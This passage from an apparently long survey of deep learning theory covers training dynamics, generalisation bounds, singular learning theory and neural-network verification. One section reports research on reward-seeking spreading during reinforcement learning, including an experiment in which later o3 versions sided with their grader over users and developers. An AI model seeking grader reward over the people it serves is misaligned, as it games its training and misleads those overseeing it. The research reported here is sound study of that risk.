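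Something similar happens in large networks. If the weights oscillate by an amount x along the sharpest direction, the oscillation adds about ½Sx² to the loss, where S is the sharpness. S depends on the other weights, so gradient descent reduces this extra loss by moving them to flatter ground. Cohen and colleagues (2025) averaged over the oscillations to obtain what they call a central flow. For a single unstable direction it is

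dw/dt = −∇L(w) − ½σ²∇S(w),

where w stands for all the weights and σ² is the average squared size of the oscillation. At the edge, the sharpness has stopped changing, so ∇S·dw/dt = 0. Solving for σ² gives

σ² = −2(∇L·∇S)/|∇S|².

Researchers can therefore calculate both the smooth path and the size of the zigzags around it. Simon and colleagues, including Jeremy Cohen, report that flows of this kind closely match the whole course of training in realistic networks, for several optimisers. For full-batch gradient descent, the learning rate then affects the path mainly by adding a penalty on curvature that theorists can write down.

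This detailed prediction applies to unsimplified networks and doesn't require knowing what any neuron does. But language models train on small random batches, and theorists have extended the account to such training only in special cases. They also haven't explained quantitatively why the sharpness rises, except in simple models such as deep linear networks.

### The case for a learning mechanics

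Simon and colleagues regard these results as parts of a single emerging theory, which they call "learning mechanics" by analogy with the mechanics of physics. They offer five lines of evidence for it: solvable networks, infinite limits, simple empirical laws (including scaling laws and the edge of stability), the theory of hyperparameters, and universality, meaning that networks with different designs often end up alike.

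Diffusion models, which turn random noise into pictures, are an example of universality. Models with quite different architectures produce nearly identical images from the same noise. The internal representations of language models also become more like those of vision models as the language models improve. If such similarities are general, a result about one network should carry over to others. But it is less clear how general they are. There are many ways to compare two sets of activations, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge recent work in which the apparent convergence depends crucially on which one is used.

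They aim to predict the average-case behavior of coarse quantities such as the loss, and expect the theory to fail for many small or handcrafted networks. Much of the work assumes that a finite network is a rough approximation to an infinite one, so that finite size saves computation but usually makes performance worse. They say this assumption would be refuted by evidence that finite size brings a general benefit obtainable in no other way. The image network that got worse as Vyas and colleagues widened it probably isn't such evidence, because it was approaching the lazy limit and μP leads to a different limit.

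Sceptics point out that capable people have looked for a theory of deep learning for decades. Simon and colleagues answer that today's networks are recent, that experiments on them are quick, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. They accept that a theory of large language models is far off, but argue that "local theories" of small pieces are already useful. Others want a theory of data instead, but Simon and colleagues think both are necessary. They also doubt that AI working alone will suddenly solve the problem before people do, and add that a theory people can follow would help them oversee AI.

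The online review *Quick Paper Review* calls this last reply the weakest, largely because the reviewer doubts that present theory is useful. The reviewer thinks Simon and colleagues make a stronger case that some theory will exist than that it will be broad or useful, and that learning mechanics has so far mostly explained phenomena that experimenters had already found. The reviewer treats μP as the notable exception, but notes that such rules can also be found by experiment or from a simple toy model. For example, the derivation from Adam's step size takes a few lines and no infinite limits.

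The reviewer's larger complaint is that learning mechanics is not ambitious enough, because it offers "no hope to understand the algorithms learned by any particular network", let alone a rigorous way to audit one. In a later exchange, the reviewer compared the field with astronomy. Before the Second World War, physicists knew what the sun was made of and how it produced energy, as well as statistical relations between the mass, brightness and temperature of stars. Scaling laws are deep learning theory's counterpart to those statistical relations. But the theory has only a rudimentary account of how gradient descent produces capable systems, which would correspond to knowing the sun's composition and energy source.

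A commenter on the review suggested instead that if sophisticated theories of training have so little to contribute to frontier models, the important structure may lie in the data. The reviewer answered that toy models of how networks pack features together had been more productive than all of deep learning theory, since at least one frontier laboratory uses techniques derived from them.

A few days later the reviewer published *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. The reviewer had thought of μP as the achievement of one brilliant person, Greg Yang, but on rereading the literature found that his work grew out of earlier research at Google Brain on how signals pass through networks with random weights. It also extended the mean-field theory of two-layer networks. So at least one tradition had made cumulative progress and produced predictions that experiments confirmed.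 The reviewer still considered a theory of why networks generalise, which features they learn and why particular architectures work to be "far from established", and said in a comment that μP by itself has no relevance to safety.

This change of mind is about whether the field makes progress, and it doesn't resolve the complaint about ambition. Simon and colleagues largely concede that complaint, since they leave the study of learned mechanisms to interpretability. They disagree with the critic mainly about whether a theory that omits so much deserves to be called a theory of deep learning.

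### What a forecast of the loss leaves out

A language model's loss is averaged over so many tokens that learning an important ability may barely change it. Suppose that answers to one kind of chemistry question make up one token in 100,000. If a model's probability of giving the right token rises from 1 to 99 per cent, the loss on those tokens falls by ln 99, or about 4.6, but the average loss falls by only 0.000046. A loss forecast accurate to two decimal places therefore could not show whether the model had learned the chemistry, and two models with the same loss could differ completely in their ability to answer these questions.

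Even a forecast of the loss on the right kind of question can mislead if the test is stricter than the loss. If an answer of 20 tokens counts only when every token is correct, and the tokens are assumed to be independent, a model that gets each token right 80 per cent of the time gives a perfect answer about 1 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per token the figure is 36 per cent, and at 99 per cent it is 82 per cent. Gradual improvement in the loss can therefore look like an ability appearing suddenly. A developer who knows the scoring rule can allow for this, but has to know in advance which ability to test.

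The loss is even less informative about a model's aims. It measures how well the model predicts text, and a good predictor has to predict both honest and dishonest writers. The loss also doesn't show how a chatbot built from that model will behave, because that depends partly on later training with a different objective. Simon and colleagues also treat a model's capabilities, personality and goals as a separate level. They compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of this third level to psychology.

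### Predicting which traits spread

Some researchers now want to forecast behaviour at that level too, during reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and an update to the model makes high-scoring attempts more likely. An update can also spread habits the grader doesn't score. If a model's careful answers happen to begin with an apology, rewarding careful answers will produce more apologies.

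*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks this process with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In its simplest form,

ΔT = Cov(w, z).

Here z is 1 for an answer with the trait and 0 for one without it, T is the average of z over the model's answers, and w is an answer's probability after the update divided by its probability before. Suppose half of a model's answers begin with an apology, and an update makes those answers 1.2 times as likely and the others 0.8 times as likely. The averages of wz, w and z are 0.6, 1 and 0.5. The covariance of w and z is therefore 0.6 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.1, which equals the rise in apologies from 50 to 60 per cent.

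*Trait Hitchhiking* first tests this on a policy simple enough to write as a table of probabilities. The reward depended on each action's hidden quality, and the experiments varied the trait's initial frequency and its correlation with quality. Traits positively correlated with reward became more common, negatively correlated ones became rarer, and the equation matched the curves very well. A trait that no available action displayed could not spread, even if it would have correlated strongly with reward.

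The Price equation is an identity that holds for any update if w is the change in probability that the update actually produced, which makes the close fit less surprising. Forecasting a trait would require knowing the covariance beforehand, and the covariance can change as the model changes.

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues describe a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They tested it on several reinforcement learning set-ups. Debate about misaligned traits has so far relied mainly on qualitative argument, and the researchers hope that identifying the pressures behind these traits will let developers deal with the cause.

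The framework predicts that more varied training, with the amount of computation held fixed, favours strategies that work across many environments. Reward-seeking is one such strategy, because working out what the grader rewards helps in every task, whereas a trick for one kind of programming problem earns reward only there. *Physics of RL* reached a similar conclusion earlier from a toy model, in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the tasks are diverse enough. The boundary between the cases where it dominates and those where it does not is roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes, as in a scaling law.

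The evidence from real models is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported an experiment on versions of OpenAI's o3 taken from a single reinforcement learning run. They taught each version, through synthetic documents, that its grader liked one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions sided more with the grader than earlier ones did. In December, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) described an attempt to replicate this on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. This attempt was one person's course project, and the two models were trained differently, so both results may well be right. But a theory that forecast traits as reliably as scaling laws forecast loss would have let someone predict which model would show the effect.

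## Random labels and the search for guarantees on unseen data

Scaling laws and other forecasts of training come without guarantees, since a curve that fitted twenty models may miss the twenty-first. Statistical learning theory, which is older than deep learning, aims at guarantees. Its typical result is a generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on its training data. Suppose the training set consists of n independent examples from some source, such as all the photographs that people might upload to a website. A bound then has the form

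test error ≤ training error + gap,

and it holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number such as 0.05 that allows for an unlucky training set. Test error here means the average error over everything the source might produce.

The gap depends on n, on δ and on some measure of complexity. Complexity matters because training searches through many possible rules. A rule chosen in advance that gets 95 per cent of a thousand examples right is probably about that accurate in general, but the same score may be luck if the rule is the best of an enormous number tried. Theorists therefore have to measure how many different rules a network could have learned.

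### Why the classical measures failed

One classical measure is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, which is the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. A straight line can split three points in a plane into any two groups, unless the points lie in a row, but no four points allow every split, so straight lines have a VC dimension of 3. The bound on the gap between training and test error shrinks roughly as the square root of the ratio of the VC dimension to the number of training examples, so it is informative only if the examples far outnumber the VC dimension.

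The VC dimension of a neural network is typically at least the number of its weights. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, note that a first layer of only 72 neurons has more weights than there are MNIST training images. Each image has 784 pixels, so the layer has 56,448 weights, compared with 55,000 training images. For the networks they trained, the best known upper bounds on the VC dimension ranged from 26 million to 187 million.

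Rademacher complexity instead depends on the training data. It assigns random labels of +1 and −1 to the training inputs and measures how closely, on average, the best member of the family can match them. A family that can match any labels scores 1, the maximum, and the resulting bound is "vacuous", meaning that it does not guarantee better accuracy than guessing.

### Training on random labels

In the mid-2010s, many theorists hoped that a better measure of complexity would show that networks were simple in practice. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed how much such a measure would have to explain. They replaced the label on each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs with a random one, then trained standard networks on the result without changing the settings.

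A small version of the image network Inception, with 1.65 million weights, matched the random labels on 100 per cent of the training images. It scored 9.78 per cent on the test images, about the 10 per cent expected from guessing among the ten classes. Trained in the same way on the true labels, it scored 100 per cent on the training images and 85.75 per cent on the test images. A plain network with three hidden layers also fitted every random label, and AlexNet, an older image network, fitted 99.82 per cent of them. Training took longer than with true labels, but only by a small factor.

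The networks still fitted the training set when Zhang and colleagues scrambled the images instead of the labels, either by shuffling the pixels of each image differently or by replacing the images with noise. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, the full-sized Inception fitted 95.2 per cent of the random labels. When only some of the CIFAR-10 labels were random, the network fitted all of them, and its test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

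These experiments rule out explanations based on a measure of complexity that depends only on the architecture and the training procedure, because such a measure has the same value for true and random labels. With random labels, the small Inception had a gap of 90 percentage points between training and test accuracy. Any valid bound based on such a measure must therefore be at least 90 points for the true labels too, although the real gap there was 14. This rules out VC dimension and Rademacher complexity for the whole family of networks, as well as uniform stability, which measures how much replacing one example can change the result of training. It does not rule out measures that depend on the weights a particular run produced.

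Another candidate explanation was regularisation, meaning additions to training that discourage overfitting. Weight decay penalises large weights, dropout switches off random neurons during training, and data augmentation supplies altered copies of the images. Without random cropping or weight decay, the small Inception's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 89.05 to 85.75 per cent. On ImageNet, removing all regularisation lowered accuracy more, from 77.84 to 59.80 per cent, but this was still far above the 0.1 per cent expected from guessing. Regularisation also did not reliably prevent memorisation. With dropout and weight decay, Inception still fitted 91 per cent of the random ImageNet labels, though AlexNet with weight decay failed to fit the random labels of CIFAR-10.

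Small weights also seemed a promising explanation, because when gradient descent starts from zero on a linear model, it finds the smallest solution that fits the data. Zhang and colleagues computed such solutions for MNIST and got a test error of 1.2 per cent. Preprocessing the images halved the error but increased the size of the solution from about 220 to 390, so the smaller solution was not the more accurate one.

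### The limits of uniform convergence

Researchers responded with bounds that depend on the trained weights, for instance on how far the weights have moved from their starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that such bounds could get worse with more data. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, one image at a time. As the number of training images n increased, the test error fell as n^(−0.43), while the bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. The bounds scaled better with larger batches.

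Nagarajan and Kolter attributed the problem to uniform convergence, the technique behind nearly all of these bounds. It requires the training error to be close to the test error for every function in some class at once. They shrank the class as far as possible, keeping only the functions that training produces, all with a test error below some small ε. For a linear classifier with many irrelevant inputs, they proved that the bound is still at least 1 − ε.

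An experiment shows how this happens. A ReLU network with 100,000 neurons learned to tell which of two concentric spheres a point was on. The spheres were in 1,000 dimensions and had radii of 1 and 1.1. The network did well on new points. But when every training point was moved straight across to the other sphere and relabeled to match, the network got all of them wrong, even when there were some 60,000. Taken on their own, the moved points are just as likely a random sample as the original ones. A uniform convergence bound has to cover this pairing of network and sample too, so it cannot be small.

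The result covers only two-sided bounds, which also limit how far the training error can exceed the test error. It leaves open whether uniform convergence works for training with explicit regularisation. Nagarajan and Kolter also accept that a modified version of a network may have a good bound, although this would not fully explain why the original generalises. Most of the useful bounds since then have been for modified networks.

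### Counting bits

These bounds measure how briefly one can describe the trained network. Fix a single classifier before seeing the data. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the probability that its test error exceeds its training error by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). Now consider every classifier that has a description of K bits. There are at most 2^K of them, so the probability that even one misleads by more than t is at most 2^K·e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives

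gap ≤ √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

Researchers must choose the description language before they look at the data, but it can include the architecture and the random starting weights without adding to the description's length.

With a million examples and δ = 0.05, a network that compresses to 100,000 bits, or about 12 kilobytes, has a gap of at most 0.19. A network with ten million weights of 16 bits each takes 160 million bits uncompressed, and the formula gives a bound of 7.4, which guarantees nothing because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

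Unlike VC dimension, the number of bits also distinguishes learning from memorising. A million random yes-or-no labels contain a million bits of information. Anyone who had the images could recover the labels from a network that had memorised them, so describing the network takes about a million bits. The formula then gives an upper bound of 0.59, which is correctly above the actual gap of 0.5.

An ordinary test set is the case K = 0, because nobody used the test examples to choose the network. With 10,000 examples, the formula limits the gap to 0.012. Testing is therefore a much better way to certify a network than any bound computed from its training data. A compression bound is useful mainly as an explanation, because it derives good performance from a measurable property of the trained network.

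Dziugaite and Roy obtained the first informative guarantees on unseen data for networks with far more weights than training examples. They used a PAC-Bayes bound, which applies to a probability distribution over weights rather than a single setting. It replaces K ln 2 with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far this distribution is from one chosen before training. If many settings near the trained weights work about equally well, the distribution doesn't have to specify the weights precisely, so the divergence is small.

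They trained networks to separate the MNIST digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, then adjusted the weights and the amount of random noise on each to get the best bound. For a network with 471,000 weights, the divergence was 5,144, or about 7,400 bits. The noisy network was wrong on 2.8 per cent of the training images, so the simple square-root formula would give a bound of about 24 per cent. A sharper version of the inequality gave 16.1 per cent. The bounds for all their networks were between 16 and 23 per cent, while the measured test error was about 3 per cent. With random labels, the divergence rose to 201,131 and the bound was vacuous, as it should be. These guarantees cover a network that adds fresh noise to its weights on every use, not the ordinary network they started from.

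### Bounds for language models

Two features of language models complicate the argument. Their loss has no upper limit, because a model can give the correct token a probability close to zero. Researchers deal with this by "smoothing" the predictions, giving every token a small minimum probability. The tokens in a text also depend on one another, so they are not independent examples.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, treated each whole document as one example. They trained a network of the same design as the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million weights, but allowed only changes to the weights that they could record in very few bits. They proved that this network predicts the wrong next token at most 96.4 per cent of the time, whereas random guessing is wrong 99.998 per cent of the time. The network had learned something that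 extends to new documents, though it often wrote ungrammatical text. When the same network was trained normally, the bound on its loss was 70.8 bits per token, which is too high to show that it does better than random guessing, at 15.6 bits.

Counting tokens instead of documents makes n much larger. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, using a version of Hoeffding's inequality for dependent data. This let them compute bounds for public copies of Meta's LLaMA 2 models with every weight rounded to 2 bits. On a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens, the bound on next-token errors was 47.5 per cent for the model with 7 billion weights and 58.3 per cent for the one with 70 billion. The larger model has the weaker guarantee, despite being the better model, because at 2 bits per weight the formula adds about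 20 percentage points to its bound and only about 6 to the smaller model's.

These rounded models write good text, so the bound comes close to covering the models people use, although the versions tuned for chat had looser bounds. But it applies to an average over contexts already in the dataset, where only the next token is new. Lotfi and colleagues argue that predicting that token still requires generalisation, because many different tokens can follow most contexts. In the GPT-2 family, an estimate of the quantity they bound also tracked accuracy on other tasks very closely, but the theorem guarantees nothing about prompts outside the dataset.

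*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) tightened the same kind of bound by accounting for how much the loss varies from token to token. Its main measure of complexity is C, the size of the compressed model, in natural-logarithm units, divided by the number of training tokens. The largest term in the bound is C ln V, where V is the number of possible tokens. In a typical case, with 20 training tokens per weight, weights rounded to 3 bits and a V of 50,000, that term is about 1.2. Smoothing adds 0.5, and rounding and the variation in the loss add a little over 0.1. The bound is therefore about 1.8 higher than the training loss, which is about 2. The model gives the correct training token a probability of about one in seven, but the bound guarantees only about one in 45.

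They tested this on Pythia, a family of open models, with the weights rounded to 4 bits. The bounds improved as the models grew, even though the number of training tokens per weight stayed the same, partly because the loss of larger models varies less. Finzi and colleagues also estimated how much information a model takes from its data. For each token, they subtracted the model's final loss from its loss the first time it processed that token, then added up the differences. This total grew only as about the square root of the dataset's size. If that continues, the largest term in the bound will shrink towards zero.

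All of these guarantees for language models apply to rounded or otherwise compressed versions of the models, with smoothed predictions. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) seeks bounds that need no modification of the trained network.

### Singular learning theory

The main alternative account is singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe began to develop in the late 1990s. It treats a solution as simpler when a larger volume of weight settings around it has nearly the same loss. As ε shrinks, the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum falls roughly as ε^λ, where λ is called the learning coefficient. A conventional statistical model with d parameters and a single best setting has λ = d/2. In a neural network, many settings compute the same function, so λ can be much smaller.

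The four-weight network for |x| is an example. If the training data include positive and negative numbers, a correct solution needs only a₁b₁ = 1 and a₂b₂ = −1, with a₁ positive and a₂ negative. Each pair of weights can vary along a curve without changing the output, so λ is 1 instead of 2.

Watanabe's central theorem concerns a Bayesian learner, which weights every setting by how well it explains the data. For large n, the total cost of encoding n examples is approximately

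nL + λ ln n,

where L is the average loss of the best setting. The term λ ln n has the same role as K ln 2 in the compression bound. With a million examples, it is 13.8 for the four-weight network, and would be 27.6 if all four weights counted fully. One more example raises it by about λ/n, which is the learner's expected excess loss on new data. The formula also implies that a Bayesian learner will prefer a slightly worse solution with a smaller λ while data are scarce, and switch to a better one when n times the difference in L exceeds ln n times the difference in λ.

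Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a language model. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) estimated it by sampling weights near the trained ones and measuring how much the loss rises. Their estimates agreed with the known values for deep linear networks. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked the estimate while training a small two-layer language model and used it to divide the training into stages. The model learned common pairs of tokens first, then longer phrases, and later how to continue patterns from earlier in the text. In 2025, Urdshals and colleagues reported that the estimate was closely correlated with how far they could compress the Pythia models, so the two accounts may describe much the same thing.

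This is decent evidence that the learning coefficient measures a real property of trained networks, but it is not a guarantee. The theorem assumes a Bayesian learner and a large sample, whereas networks learn by gradient descent, and the estimates for large language models have no proven margin of error.

### How much mystery is left

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) argues that deep learning never required anyone to rethink generalisation. Wilson, a co-author of all three sets of language-model bounds, shows that much simpler models behave the same way. A polynomial of degree 150, with penalties that increase for higher powers of x, fits simple patterns where they exist but can also fit pure noise exactly. A Gaussian process, a classical statistical method, reproduces the results of the experiment with partly random CIFAR-10 labels. Both models can represent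 almost anything but tend towards simple solutions, which Wilson calls a soft inductive bias.

The mathematics for guarantees on unseen data has existed for decades and can give fairly tight results. Wilson cites a compression bound of 16.6 per cent on the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of weights. Zhang and colleagues had written that nobody had found a "precise formal measure under which these enormous models are simple". Wilson answers that the length of the shortest program that produces the trained network is such a measure, and that the size of a compressed file of the network gives an upper limit on that length.

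Zhang and colleagues had already restated their position in 2021, in a version of their paper titled "Understanding deep learning (still) requires rethinking generalization". Another reply to Wilson is that a small file proves that a network is simple but doesn't explain why training found a simple one. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge this about their own bounds. Wilson calls it a "fascinating open question" why larger networks seem more strongly biased towards simple solutions, and suggests that such solutions take up a larger share of the possible weights as networks grow. Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem is a further difficulty, because in their examples even PAC-Bayes bounds are nearly vacuous for the original network.

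Wilson is right that it is not paradoxical for a network to generalise when it could also memorise noise. But much of the learning question remains open, because the bounds rely on measured compressibility, and a full explanation would have to derive that compressibility from the data and the training procedure.

### Average error and particular inputs

Even a very tight bound would limit only the average error on data from the same source as the training data. For example, the four-weight network that learned from a single positive number could have an excellent bound for positive inputs and still return 0.6 for −3.

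Rare failures barely affect an average. If a network fails disastrously on one input in a million, its error rate rises by only 0.000001, which is negligible compared with a gap of 0.19. Testing can set a tighter limit on the failure rate, but showing with 95 per cent confidence that it is below one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure.

A hostile user can search for inputs that a network gets wrong, so even a tiny failure rate on random inputs offers little protection. Nagarajan and Kolter trained a network on points from two spheres, and it had a low error on random points. Yet by moving each training point a short distance, they could produce tens of thousands of points that the network got wrong. Ruling out such inputs requires a proof that covers every input in a stated region, and engineers have produced such proofs for some small networks.

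## Collision-avoidance networks and what can be proved about outputs

The best-known proofs of this kind concern ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another one. The system used a lookup table to convert sensor readings into advice, but the table took up more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Engineers trained 45 small networks as a possible replacement, which together took up less than 3 megabytes. Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations cannot rule out a bad answer between the tested points. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, therefore tried to prove ten properties of the networks.

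Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLU neurons in total, and about 13,000 weights. Its five inputs are the distance ρ to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the direction θ to the intruder, the intruder's heading ψ relative to the aircraft's own, and the two speeds. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. There is one network for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

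One property is that if the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, "clear of conflict" must not win. In symbols, if

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960,

then

y_clear > min(y_weak left, y_weak right, y_strong left, y_strong right),

with distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second. These conditions cover infinitely many situations, but they are still a small corner of what the network might encounter. The aircraft are approaching each other at more than 1,900 feet per second, so they would meet in less than a second.

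### Bounds and cases

A verifier is a program that looks for an input that meets the conditions but breaks the requirement on the outputs. If it finds one, it has a counterexample, and if it can show that none exists, it has proved the property. A network with two neurons is enough to show the method:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1).

Suppose x can be anything from 0 to 2, and the property is that the output never exceeds 1.5.

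The simplest approach is to pass intervals through the layers. The neuron that computes ReLU(x) outputs a value in [0, 2]. The other neuron receives a value in [−1, 1] and outputs one in [0, 1]. Their difference is therefore between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it allows combinations of neuron outputs that no input produces. For example, the difference could be −1 only if x were 0 for the first neuron and 2 for the second.

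The verifier can tighten the bound by splitting the input range at x = 1, where the neuron for ReLU(x − 1) switches on. From 0 to 1 that neuron is off, so f(x) = x, which ranges over [0, 1]. From 1 to 2 both neurons are on, so f(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1. The true range is therefore [0, 1], and the property holds. The verifier has to treat each piece as a linear formula so that the two x's cancel, because intervals alone would still give [0, 2] for the piece from 1 to 2.

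Newer verifiers avoid many splits by enclosing each uncertain ReLU between two straight lines. For z between −1 and 1,

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2,

where α can be any slope from 0 to 1. Putting z = x − 1 into f gives

x/2 ≤ f(x) ≤ x − α(x − 1).

With α = 0 the upper bound rises to 2, but with α = 1 it is 1 everywhere, so the verifier gets the exact range without splitting. It can find good slopes by following a gradient, much as training finds good weights. In a larger network the bounds are usually still looser than the true range, and the verifier splits neurons until they are tight enough to decide whether the property holds.

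### What Katz and colleagues found

Katz and colleagues' verifier, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving systems of linear inequalities. It lets a neuron's input and output temporarily violate the ReLU function, then repairs the violations one by one. It splits the problem into two cases, one with the neuron "on" and one with it "off", only after repairing the same neuron five times.

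The head-on property held for all 42 networks to which it applied, and the proofs took about 11 minutes per network. Reluplex checked 171 combinations of network and property across all ten properties. It proved the property in 130, found counterexamples in 36 and ran out of time on 5. The completed runs took about ten days of computing, including 50 hours to prove that one network outputs "clear of conflict" whenever the intruder is far enough away.

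One counterexample revealed a real fault. When the previous advice was "weak left" and there was plenty of time before the aircraft lost vertical separation, the network should have either repeated that advice or reported that the way was clear. After 11 hours, Reluplex found an input for which the network did neither, and its output differed from the lookup table's. Simulations had already shown signs of this discrepancy, and the engineers planned to retrain the network.

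The other 35 counterexamples violated a property requiring that "clear of conflict" never be the worst option when the intruder is distant and much slower. The networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. The engineers decided that this was acceptable, so in these cases the property needed correcting rather than the networks.

### Why the number of cases grows

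Once a verifier has fixed every neuron as on or off, the whole network is a linear formula whose properties are easy to check. But n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ on-off combinations, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons.

Katz and colleagues proved that no trick is likely to avoid this growth for all networks, because the general problem is NP-complete. They showed how to turn a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, known as 3-SAT, asks for true or false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "A or B or C". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, then

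y = 1 − ReLU(1 − A − B − C)

is 1 when at least one of the three is true and 0 when none is. A network can compute such a y for every clause and add them up, with a few extra neurons to keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. The puzzle has a solution exactly if the sum can reach the number of clauses. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT puzzle, and on thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. Checking a proposed counterexample is easy by comparison, since one only has to run the network on it.

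NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and the aircraft networks were much easier to verify than that. Reluplex often needed to split only about a tenth of the neurons to settle all the others, and its nested splits never came close to 300 deep.

### Larger networks

Researchers have held an annual verification competition since 2020, and progress on the aircraft networks has been dramatic. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu cases with a limit of 116 seconds for each. The overall winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines adjustable straight-line bounds with splitting. These are some of its results:

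| Networks | Weights in each | Cases | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| TinyImageNet photo classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| VGG-16 photo classifier | 138 million | 18 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

The number of weights seems to be a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Some of the VGG-16 cases allow only a single pixel to change, so most neurons can't switch between active and inactive. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but every pixel can change, and attention uses operations that are harder to bound with straight lines than ReLU. The α,β-CROWN team designed the transformer cases and left out most of those that were easy to prove or refute.

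α,β-CROWN won again in 2026, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. VGG-16 was still the largest network. Second place among 13 tools went to Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University had created in two months with Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code.

A verifier is a program, so it can have bugs. The 2025 competition included 50 cases in which the designers had hidden a counterexample, so the property in each case was false. Two tools still reported proofs, one for 12 of these cases and the other for 18. Kaulen and colleagues would eventually like to require each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check. It would then matter much less whether a person or an AI had written the verifier.

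Rounding causes a subtler problem. Most proofs treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round. In 2025, some counterexamples broke a property on one machine but not on another. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues specified which software decides whether a counterexample is valid. If a counterexample broke the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, its finder got the points but could not use it to overturn a rival's proof. They describe this as a compromise, because the specified software rounds too. Katz and colleagues had the same problem with Reluplex, which monitored its rounding errors but couldn't guarantee they were harmless.

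### Robust images and random noise

For image classifiers, researchers usually try to prove local robustness, which means that no change smaller than some limit to a given photograph changes its label. They then report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which they can prove robustness. De Palma and colleagues (2023) trained networks for this on CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy was about 63 per cent when every colour value could change by up to 2/255 of its range, and about 35 per cent at 8/255. Training for robustness also lowered ordinary accuracy, to about 80 and 53 per cent respectively, while standard networks exceed 95 per cent.

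Randomised smoothing gives a different kind of guarantee and works for much larger networks. Jeremy Cohen, who later worked on the edge of stability, developed it with Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter in 2019. Their method adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. Suppose that label has probability p. Moving the original image by a distance d shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and in the worst case this lowers the probability to

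Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

where Φ(s) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below s. The label cannot change while this stays above one half, so the result is certain within a radius of

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

The formula is exact, but nobody can calculate p exactly. Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and used a lower limit that holds with 99.9 per cent confidence, so up to one certificate in a thousand could be wrong. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower limit on p is only 0.99993, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ. The guarantee applies to the vote over noisy copies, not to the original network.

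On ImageNet, they certified 49 per cent of test images at a radius of 0.5. Carlini and colleagues (2022) raised this to 71 per cent by using a diffusion model to remove noise before classification. A radius of 0.5 covers changing one colour value by half its range, or all 150,528 values by about a third of one brightness step each.

Smoothing requires only the network's outputs, so it would work on a sealed box of the kind Ashby described, provided the engineer could query it enough times. This counts against the view that guarantees have to come from examining a network's internals.

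### Proofs about language models

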